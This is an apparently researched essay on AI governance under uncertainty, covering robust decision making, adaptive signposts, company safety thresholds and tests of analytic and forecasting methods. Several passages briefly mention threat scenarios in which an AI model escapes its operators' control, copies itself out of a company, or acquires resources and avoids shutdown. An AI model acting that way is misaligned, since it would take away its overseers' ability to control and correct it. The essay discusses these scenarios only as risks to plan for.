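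*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as taxing carbon. They modelled a population of energy users who learn about new technologies from one another. A search program picked 1,611 varied combinations of assumptions to represent a range of possibilities too large to test in full. Robalino and Lempert then measured each policy's regret, concentrating on the five assumptions that mattered most. Combining the tax with subsidies did better than the tax alone if users had varied preferences and either the technology became cheaper as more people adopted it or early users learned something from it. They also mapped which probabilities would favour each policy, and the combination did better when serious climate damage and these market complications were both at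 least moderately likely. Finally, they searched across the assumptions they had set aside, looking for futures that would overturn the result, and found none.

Robalino and Lempert's study was credible partly because they kept only futures in which the model also reproduced about 50 years of economic growth and energy use. Nobody has 50 years of data on how licensing affects advanced AI, so an analyst has much less basis for ruling out an implausible model. Running a poor model 10,000 times also can't produce a future that its design doesn't allow. The method reduces the risk of relying on one forecast, but the risk of leaving something out remains.

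### Does robustness bring the probabilities back in?

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask advocates of robust satisficing two questions. The first is whether the method relies on the probabilities it was supposed to avoid.

The case for robustness starts from the worry that a policy may be the top choice on someone's best guess but catastrophic on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The usual rules for imprecise credences don't handle this well. Some permit a policy if it is best on just one set of probabilities in the range, however eccentric. Others use only the most pessimistic set, or only the two extremes. Mogensen and Thorstad think the intuitive complaint about these rules is that a policy should do well on more of the plausible probabilities than its rivals. But that comparison requires a way to measure how much of the range each policy does well on.

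In the invented table, if we consider every possible way to divide probability among the three futures and count each equally, the licence has the highest expected value in 57% of the divisions, the disclosure duty in 39% and no new rule in 4%. Counting the divisions equally is itself an assumption about probability. Their average is a third for each future, and anyone who had assumed equal thirds would also have picked the licence. The statistician Leonard Savage objected more generally that someone who assigns probabilities to probabilities can average them and end up with an ordinary probability.

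Mogensen and Thorstad reply on behalf of robustness that, when evidence is thin, the right state of mind may itself be imprecise, in which case no probability in the range is the correct one. The size of part of the range would then not be a measure of how likely the truth is to lie there. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists.

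The reply also fails for the most common version of the method, which counts futures instead of sets of probabilities. Exactly one future will happen, so counting each equally looks much like giving each the same probability. Mogensen and Thorstad find this objection harder to answer. Suppose that a payoff of 5 is good enough in the table with the ban. Every policy then passes in exactly one future. If an analyst divides severe risk into "severe and sudden" and "severe and gradual", with the same payoffs, the ban passes in two futures and wins, even though only the description has changed.

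An analyst can limit this problem by using the count to find a policy's weaknesses rather than to score it. If the analysts had included twice as many futures with slow companies and a slow agency, the 75% success rate would have changed, but the earlier finding about those futures would still be useful.

### Why settle for good enough?

The second question is why anyone should look for a policy that is satisfactory across many futures rather than one that is best across many.

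Herbert Simon, who popularized satisficing, described someone who examines options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one, which saves effort. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this doesn't justify robust satisficing, because the minister can already see all the options side by side. Michael Slote defended a stronger view, that it can be reasonable to take a satisfactory option even when a better one is available for no extra effort, but few people would want to base a climate or AI policy on that. Defenders of robust satisficing don't have to accept Slote's view, since they can use the standard to narrow the list of policies and then reject any that is clearly worse than another.

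In their own answer, Mogensen and Thorstad compare the sets of probabilities to voters. Choosing the policy that is best on the most sets is like holding an election with one vote per voter, where similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the government divides the licence into two versions, one very slightly better if the risk is moderate and the other very slightly better if it is severe. The two versions take about 23% and 34% of the vote, and the disclosure duty wins with 39%. Vote splitting makes this rule seriously defective for policy analysis, because a policy can always be divided into many versions.

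Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If an expected value of at least 0 is acceptable, the licence gets 100% approval, the disclosure duty 74% and no new rule 33%. Dividing the licence into two versions makes no difference, because each version would also get 100%.

This defence works only if the standard is fixed. Robust decision making usually defines "good enough" as having small regret, and regret depends on the other options. If a regret of up to 8 is acceptable, the disclosure duty and the licence both pass in all three futures, but if the ban is also an option, only the licence passes. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important that irrelevant options can't change the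 result. They also think catastrophes call for a fixed standard. If the planet became uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it and every option therefore had zero regret.

Mogensen and Thorstad seem right about catastrophes. For a choice between two ways of collecting reports, where no option is disastrous, regret is a sensible measure as long as the analyst checks what happens when the list of options changes. They also admit that showing approval voting is better than one-vote elections doesn't show that it is best, and other voting methods need no standard of acceptability.

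Results cannot yet show whether these methods work, because the methods are recent and the policies they were designed for take decades to succeed or fail. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* suggests treating them as heuristics for organisations, practical procedures that deliberately ignore some information to bring out what matters most. On that view, the methods would gain support if committees that used them noticed weaknesses that other committees missed, even if no theory of rational choice endorsed the final rule.

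### What waiting is worth

A government can also put off the choice and try to learn more. The value of information is the difference between the results the government can expect with and without it.

With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the disclosure duty is the best policy, with an expected value of 5.4. If the government could find out which future it was in before choosing, it would choose no new rule in the mild future and a licence in the other two. The expected value would then be 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.5, so perfect information is worth 2.1. It is worth 0.8 with the more optimistic probabilities in the earlier table, and 2.7 if the three futures are equally likely. People who can't agree on the probabilities might therefore still agree that perfect information is worth giving up 0.5 for, but not 3.

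The licence is best in both the moderate and the severe future, so the government gains nothing by learning which of those two it faces. A study that showed only whether the risk was mild would therefore be worth the full 2.1. A study that showed only whether the risk was severe would be worth 0.6, although most people would probably commission it first.

All of this assumes that the policies will still work after the wait. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that in systems where harm spreads rapidly, the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves. For example, closing borders is most effective at containing a pandemic in the first days, when officials know the least about it. By the time they know more, the disease may have spread too widely for border closures to contain it.

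The table can include this. Suppose that if the government waits, every policy comes too late in the severe future, and the result there is −20. Waiting for perfect information is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.5, almost the same as acting at once. If each future has a probability of one third, waiting is worth −1.7, while an immediate licence would be worth 2.3. So how long a policy remains effective can matter more than how much a study would reveal, but analysts spend less time estimating that duration.

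### Adaptive plans and signposts

Governments can adopt a modest policy and decide in advance what would make them change it, so they rarely have to choose between acting now and waiting. Robalino and Lempert tested policies of this type, in which a subsidy ended if the technology reached a target market share, or if it was still below a minimum share after a set number of years.

One way to design such a plan is to look for its load-bearing assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they were false. A disclosure duty depends, among other things, on companies reporting honestly and on the government being able to introduce stricter rules within months. For each assumption, the planner can act now to make it more likely to hold, prepare a response in case it fails, and choose a signpost, an observable development that signals when the plan should change. Protecting employees who report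 problems would make honest reporting more likely. Drafting a licensing bill in advance would save time if companies stopped reporting honestly. The signpost might be an inspector finding two serious incidents in one year that companies had kept quiet about.

Suppose the government starts with the disclosure duty and switches to a licence if the signpost appears, and that switching in time improves the result in the severe future from −6 to −2. The plan's largest regret is then 2. If the three futures are equally likely, its expected value is 3.3, compared with 2.3 for an immediate licence. With those probabilities, the plan still has the higher expected value as long as the switch comes in time in more than a quarter of severe futures.

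That is a low bar, but false alarms would raise it, because the government would sometimes impose a licence on a harmless industry. A signpost also has to appear early enough to act on. "A model escapes its operators' control and causes deaths" is easy to recognise but would come too late. Another candidate, "experts become more worried", could happen at any time and means little. The most useful signposts are probably routine facts that somebody already has a duty to record. Naming the official who has to act also helps, since otherwise everybody may see the signpost and wait for somebody else.

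Keeping options open is a broader version of the same idea. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up their ability to act later. They also argue that some policies would reduce risk without slowing innovation much. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed criteria for finding similar "low-regret" policies. Bullock (2026) contrasts keeping options open with "permissionless innovation", which would leave AI mostly to existing law and voluntary standards, and with the precautionary principle, which would restrict frontier models until developers had adequately shown that they were safe.

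Hiring inspectors and drafting emergency powers make sense in nearly every future, so they are a good place to start. But holding off on regulation also closes some options, because companies build data centres, customers come to depend on products, and a richer industry has more money to oppose licensing. Someone who favours optionality should therefore check from time to time that the stricter measures are still politically possible, because without them the plan amounts to permissionless innovation, even with the extra inspectors.

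### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, governments that act too early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier recommends that public bodies act on the best evidence available, say what they are unsure of, decide in advance what would trigger stricter controls, and review their arrangements at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months. The advice is sensible, but nobody has tested the framework as a whole.

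The dispute is about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anything. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and should also help produce it, for example by making companies more open about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers who test their models. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published the same year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They pointed out that defenders of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. They also proposed starting with rules that help governments find and study risks.

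So both papers support something like the disclosure duty, and an analyst who presents them as opposed will miss their most useful point of agreement. A licence or a ban is a harder case because it restricts people before the evidence exists.

It helps to ask whether evidence of the danger would have appeared by now if the danger were real. Millions of people use chatbots every day, so if a chatbot regularly gave dangerous medical advice, somebody would probably have noticed, and a lack of reports is fairly reassuring. A lack of reported model thefts is much less reassuring in a country where companies have no duty to report them. If companies would keep quiet whether or not thefts had occurred, the lack of reports has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A government that demands proof of thefts is asking for evidence that its own laws have made hard to obtain. This is a strong argument for the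 disclosure duty but a weaker one for the licence, since the missing evidence could turn out to support the licence or count against it.

### Have companies kept to their own thresholds?

The leading AI companies already have adaptive plans of a kind. In their safety policies, they list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards they will add if a model gains one. With these "if-then commitments", companies don't need to forecast *when* a model will become dangerous.

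Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies keep these commitments. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. The companies themselves may not know whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not established this. Anthropic acted as its policy intended, but this one case is little evidence of how often companies have failed to act when a model reached a threshold, because outsiders would be least likely to hear about those failures.

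Companies can also rewrite the commitments. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. One reason to allow this is that a company's restraint protects the public less when a rival has none. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

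Vague thresholds make cooperation harder too. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations. The players could avoid a catastrophe only if they contributed enough money together. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though everyone wanted to avoid the catastrophe. AI companies are in a similar position if they are unsure where the danger begins and what their rivals would do on reaching it.

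### How far AI governance has taken these methods

Most work on AI that refers to robust decision making recommends the method without applying it. Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and include little about how companies, governments and others would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company but can't improve itself further. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps in the plans and conflicts between them. Companies that failed to act when their own triggers were met might forfeit a bond.

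Such a registry would let people say what they would do in a crisis without agreeing on how likely the crisis is. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. Mengesha argues by analogy with nuclear safety, pandemics and infrastructure, and offers no model or trial.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues have tried part of the method. They observe that planning for the most likely threat can go wrong even when that threat is roughly the right one. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as Covid-19. Choosing scenarios by hand also has dangers. Of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners used to list the abilities they needed, 12 involved terrorism.

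The team therefore chose scenarios for variety. They took four types of threat (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks) and divided each by three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations per type. They then rated how much various government capabilities would help in each scenario and compared the rankings under five decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted a capability only if it could stop a crisis by itself. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain AI systems already in use did best, at 32%.

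If most rules give the same ranking, a government could start preparing before deciding how cautious to be. The evidence that they do is slight. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, rated each capability at most twice, and say the ranking is tentative. Some agreement was also guaranteed, because four of the five rules required a capability to be at least moderately effective and differed only in their other requirements.

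Computer modelling has hardly begun. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026), a proposal also posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests building an open model that could generate tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could adapt the model and test their plans against those futures. Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The model is meant for questions such as what a think tank should have ready if China blockaded Taiwan. The answer depends on whether chip factories survive, who is in office in Washington and what the government of the Netherlands, where a crucial supplier is based, would agree to. The possible answers to a few such questions soon produce more combinations than anyone could write up as separate scenarios.

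Drescher also points out that governments and companies keep the most important developments secret, so a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to react. Another drawback Drescher sees is that if many think tanks use versions of one model, they will all miss whatever it leaves out, whereas at present they at least make different mistakes. A smaller project, *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, has simulated how growing capabilities, public harm and regulation might affect one another. Its value so far is that it makes the assumed feedback loops explicit.

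RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use people instead of computer simulations. In each two-hour game, participants advise the American president during a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs of nine scenarios, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations in total. In the scenario Predd and colleagues describe, China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announces that it already has AGI and wants the government's help. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another scenario, which begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI and involved 119 people in ten exercises.

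The games test how officials might behave in a few futures, not how a policy performs in thousands, but they can still suggest robust options. In the scenario about China, participants who feared falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Both groups first had to judge whether the claims about AGI were true, and participants wanted the government to be able to do that quickly. The government could pay for that ability now without settling the larger argument. However, checking the claims may have seemed important because the game was about disputed technical claims, so it would be worth seeing whether participants in the other scenarios want the same ability.

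RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose a strategy based on similar reasoning in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first country to get there will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, they propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops and keep its long-term options open.

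The strategy tries neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it, which makes it robust to uncertainty about who gets there first and how much they gain from it. It is less obviously robust if the main danger is that whoever builds AGI loses control of it, because stronger defences against China would do little about an American system that its own developers couldn't stop.

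## Which methods have been shown to improve analysts' judgement?

Researchers have tested some methods by comparing people who used them with people who did not. Averaging and forecasting training do well in these comparisons, but the intelligence agencies' best-known technique does not. Nobody yet knows whether governments that use robust decision making, a more complex method, choose better policies than governments that don't.

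### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the CIA, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and trust evidence for what one already believes. Analysts using the method try to reject explanations instead of confirming the one they favour. Such structured techniques became standard in American intelligence after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law required agencies to use them.

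Suppose an AI company reported 12 incidents last year and one this year. The analyst lists possible explanations for the drop across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from 2 (fits very well) to −2 (conflicts strongly).

| Evidence | The models are safer | The company looks less hard | The company hides what it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
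| It halved its testing team | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outside researchers found as many faults as last year | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| A former employee says managers discouraged written reports | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| It invited inspectors to search its records for unreported faults | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| **Sum of the negative ratings** | **−3** | **−1** | **−2** |

The analyst drops any evidence that fits every explanation equally well and adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, which here is that the company is looking less hard. The analyst then checks whether the ranking depends on one or two doubtful items, and names future developments that would change it.

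Ignoring the positive ratings is a serious flaw. Suppose somebody suggests the agency's website has been losing the reports. Nothing in the matrix conflicts with that hypothesis, so it scores 0 and ranks first, although no evidence supports it. Updating by odds avoids this mistake because it also counts supporting evidence.

A team led by the defence scientist David Mandel ran the main trial with working analysts. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, into two groups. One group took their organisation's normal course in the method and then had to use it. The other group took the course after the experiment. Both groups judged how likely a detainee was to come from each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe.

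The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained group. The average error for each tribe was 21 percentage points without the method and 26 with it. With only 25 people in each group, differences of this size could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that the method did harm. But there was no sign of a benefit, even in ranking the tribes from most to least likely. The trained analysts were much better at judging which clues were informative, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

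Both groups did badly. The researchers calculated that the right answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and copied the population shares would have been wrong by 9.5 points on average, less than half the error of either group.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the same 50 analysts had worked, rather than running a second trial. They found that 80% of the untrained group had drawn up a similar matrix without being asked, and that most of the trained group had departed from the rule of counting only negative ratings. Because most analysts in both groups put their evidence in a matrix, the trial shows little about whether doing so helps.

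### What defenders of the method say

Artner, Girven and Bruce argue in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that structured analytic techniques target known weaknesses in human thinking and let readers see how an analyst reached a conclusion. But the techniques depend on the user's skill and knowledge, and are unlikely to help anyone who uses them only as a formality. One early trial found that the technique it tested reduced confirmation bias only in people who weren't professional analysts. However, the trial tested individuals, and agencies often use the technique in groups.

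Artner and colleagues examined a small sample of real intelligence reports and found that those written using structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. This is weak evidence, because the analysts who chose to use a technique may have been more thorough anyway, and covering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make a judgement more accurate.

The method again brought no advantage in consistency when the evidence was not given as exact percentages, which defenders can object real evidence never is. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, based on phrases such as "highly likely" and informants of varying reliability. However, the participants were not analysts, and accuracy could not be measured because the cases had no correct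 answers. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, users of the method tended to count two clues that always occurred together as separate evidence, and pointing out the overlap made the mistake more common.

Poor teaching is a less convincing excuse. The British analysts took their organisation's usual course, which is based on a textbook Heuer co-wrote. If that course isn't enough, the agencies have the same problem with everyone they train. However, nobody has tested people with years of practice.

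Mandel and a colleague later reviewed six experiments and concluded that the method as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm. Mandel worked on three of the six, so they are not fully independent, but the other three also provide little support for the method. One of those three, with 191 law students, found that students using the method judged a suspect's guilt no differently from students who had only read about bias.

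Analysts may also need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer thought. When Dhami and other colleagues tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence both for and against each explanation, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

### An hour of forecasting training

Forecasting training has much better evidence behind it. The Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteer forecasters, competed in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of the project's experiments, which randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. Each year the volunteers could make forecasts on 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date.

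The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

| Year and training | People trained | People untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 119 | 152 | 10% |
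| 1, scenarios | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3, revised | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4, revised | 131 | 102 | 7% |

These gains are modest. Improving a score from 0.40 to 0.36, for example, is like raising the probability given to the outcome that occurred from 55% to 58%. But the training took no more than an hour, and it helped every year. The results include only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the estimated gains could be biased if training affected who dropped out.

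The probability training taught people to start from a comparison class (also called a reference class) and ask how often the event happened in that class. It also covered averaging estimates, using simple statistical models, and common biases. In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they used for each forecast, and those who cited comparison classes were more accurate. A module on political actors and institutions showed no such benefit. Forecasters chose which principles to apply, so this doesn't prove that comparison classes made them more accurate, but it fits the finding that the British analysts would have done better by copying the population shares.

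The scenario training asked people to challenge their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. Chang and colleagues designed it to resemble what intelligence agencies already taught, and it worked as well as the probability training in the only year they tested it separately. This is better evidence for structured techniques than any trial of the matrix.

Practice also seemed to help. People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, though having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference. However, participants chose how often to forecast, so those who did it more may have differed in other ways that affected their accuracy.

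### Averaging separate judgements

Averaging a group's estimates never gives a larger error than the group's members make on average, but it gives a smaller one only when some estimates are too high and others too low. Suppose three officials estimate that a new agency will need 6, 10 and 20 months to hire its inspectors, and it takes 13. Their errors are 7, 3 and 7 months, or 5.7 on average, while the average of their estimates is 12, which is wrong by one month. If they had said 6, 8 and 10, which are all too low, their average error would have been 5 months, and the average estimate of 8 would also have been wrong by 5.

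Mandel's team tried this with the 50 analysts' probabilities. They first adjusted each person's four figures to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each figure by the total would have reduced it to 13. Averaging all 50 sets of adjusted figures reduced the error to 9 points, and averaging the sets in groups of three achieved most of that gain.

Part of the gain could have been achieved without any judgement. Averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much, because the average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which is wrong by only 13.5 points. But the ranking of the tribes became more accurate only with larger groups of analysts, not with larger sets of random numbers.

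Averaging people's estimates takes little effort and is usually worth doing, provided they write them down before discussing them. It can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as the 2022 tournament's low forecasts of AI progress in mathematics.

### Argument mapping and separate ratings

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen et al., 2018) reports that students who practised drawing argument maps in a 12-week university seminar improved more than a comparison group on the logical-reasoning questions of the American law-school entrance test. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, so a typical seminar student improved more than about three quarters of the comparison group. Graders who didn't know who had taken the seminar also gave the seminar students' essays higher marks than essays from a similar lecture course.

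Those are large effects, but Cullen and colleagues did not assign students to the seminar at random. The students also received a lot of practice and feedback, so it is hard to know how much the maps contributed. The test measures whether people can tell what follows from a set of claims. Analysts also have to judge whether the claims are true, and there is little reason to think maps help with that.

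In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend rating the parts of a decision separately, in what they call mediating assessments, before making an overall judgement. An agency deciding whether to let a company release a model might choose four assessments in advance: what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, how secure the company is, and who would benefit. Different staff would rate each one from the evidence, without seeing the other ratings. The agency's leaders would discuss the release as a whole only after the ratings were complete. This makes it harder for an early good impression of the company to influence every later judgement.

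The evidence comes mainly from hiring. In the 1950s Kahneman had interviewers for the Israeli army rate recruits on six traits, one at a time. The sum of the ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the overall impressions interviewers had previously given. An overall impression formed after the six ratings predicted performance just as well as the sum. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) pooled many studies and estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

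In structured interviews, interviewers also ask every candidate the same questions, so the improvement can't all be attributed to separate ratings. Like Dawes's simple sums, the method is better suited to an agency's repeated decisions about companies than to the decision to create the agency.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, which found that worried and sceptical forecasters had largely different cruxes, also tested whether debate would bring their views closer together. For about two months, 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, read each other's arguments, debated and revised their forecasts. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

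The two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly moved. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so they still differed by a factor of about 170.

The participants did learn where they agreed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important work by 2100. They were also fairly close on long-run risk. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a drastic fall in human wellbeing within the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

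Much of the remaining disagreement was about how quickly things would go wrong and which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics expected slower change and thought that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed strong evidence. The worried group thought that building something more capable than humans was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise. The most useful short-term question was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

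The project can't show that collaboration improves judgement, because it had no comparison group and nobody knows which camp is right. It does suggest that a few more meetings are unlikely to produce agreement. A ministry whose advisers are split this way would probably do better to look for policies both camps can accept.

### How far the results carry over

Most of these trials used questions with known answers, or answers that arrived within months. A government that licenses AI developers may never learn whether licensing was the right decision, because it can't see what would have happened without it. Its analysts therefore can't learn from their results as tournament forecasters do.

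Mandel's team also gave the analysts all four possible tribes and every relevant clue, whereas an analyst investigating a fall in incident reports has to think of the explanations first. The team argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test Heuer's first step, listing every explanation one can think of, which may be the most useful part of the method.

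Forecasting training probably improves judgement on some of the smaller questions inside a policy decision. Analysts will never be able to check a forecast of whether licensing would be good for the world, but they can check whether the agency fills half its technical posts within a year, and they can use other new agencies as a comparison class. Someone who is good at such questions will give better advice on whether a policy is practical, but there is much less reason to trust their view of an unprecedented danger.

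### What one person can practise

Making short-term forecasts and scoring them has the best support, because it applies what the trained forecasters learned. An analyst might write down five forecasts a month about bills, company announcements or test results, each with a deadline and a probability. It helps to record the comparison class first and note any reason for departing from it. Once the outcomes are known, the analyst can compare their average Brier score with the score they would have got using the comparison class alone.

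A short forecasting record can be misleading. If someone gives 20 unrelated events a 70% chance each, about 14 should happen, but anything from 10 to 18 is unsurprising. With 200 such forecasts, the range is proportionally narrower, at about 127 to 153. Correcting for a bias one has only read about is also risky until the record is fairly long. A study of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts found that the analysts were underconfident, so the usual warnings about overconfidence could have made their forecasts worse.

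Predictions that nobody will score for years are still worth writing down, with the reasons, because people misremember what they predicted. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. This is good evidence that people need a record, but it doesn't show that keeping one improves their later judgement.

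An analyst with no colleague to ask can still get a small part of the benefit of averaging, with little effort, by answering the same question twice and averaging the answers. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) found that the average of two guesses from one person was more accurate than either guess. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

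Comparing one's own list of considerations with an expert's has the weakest support. The analyst picks a policy that a specialist has already assessed, lists considerations before reading the assessment, and then notes what each missed. The experiments on producing lists show that people recognise important omissions when they see them, but not that they omit less the next time. Gary Klein and Joseph Borders (2016) tested a similar exercise on American soldiers and Marines, who ranked their options in a scenario and then saw experts' rankings and reasons. The trainees' rankings moved closer to the experts', which improves their judgement only if the experts were right.

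The exercise is still worth an afternoon if the analyst asks, for each omission, which prompt would have reminded them of it. An analyst who keeps forgetting to consider how companies will respond to a rule can put that question at the top of the next list.

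## What can AI systems contribute to this work?

An analyst can now give a language model a policy question and within a minute receive 40 considerations, an outline of the argument and a probability. Researchers have tested the probabilities far more thoroughly than the considerations or outlines, because they can check many forecasts within months.

### Long lists with the same ideas

A model can produce any number of suggestions, but they tend to resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models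 were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When the request was for a metaphor about time, most answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver.

These scores exaggerate the problem, because two answers to one request share a subject even if they have no idea in common. According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), answers that expressed different ideas scored above 0.7 on about half of the requests. Counting ideas directly shows that repetition varies by topic. The most common idea accounted for about 72% of answers on change and 68% on time, but only 23% on nature. Time, the original study's best-known example, was one of the worst cases. An analyst can't tell in advance how often answers to a policy question will repeat the same idea.

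Jiang and colleagues suspect that models are alike because companies train them on overlapping data, though the companies don't publish enough to confirm it. This would explain how even a long list can have a blind spot. A model's list of considerations about a duty to report AI incidents will probably include leaks and the incentive to stop looking for faults, since people have written about both in other industries. But if the agency's lawyers hold up every outgoing warning for three weeks and nobody has written this down, the list will omit the delay whether it has 20 items or 200. Comparing two models' lists may not reveal the gap, because a large overlap may only reflect shared training data.

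People who use the models also produce more similar work. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had nearly 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. Five officials who each consult a chatbot before a meeting may arrive with nearly the same list of considerations.

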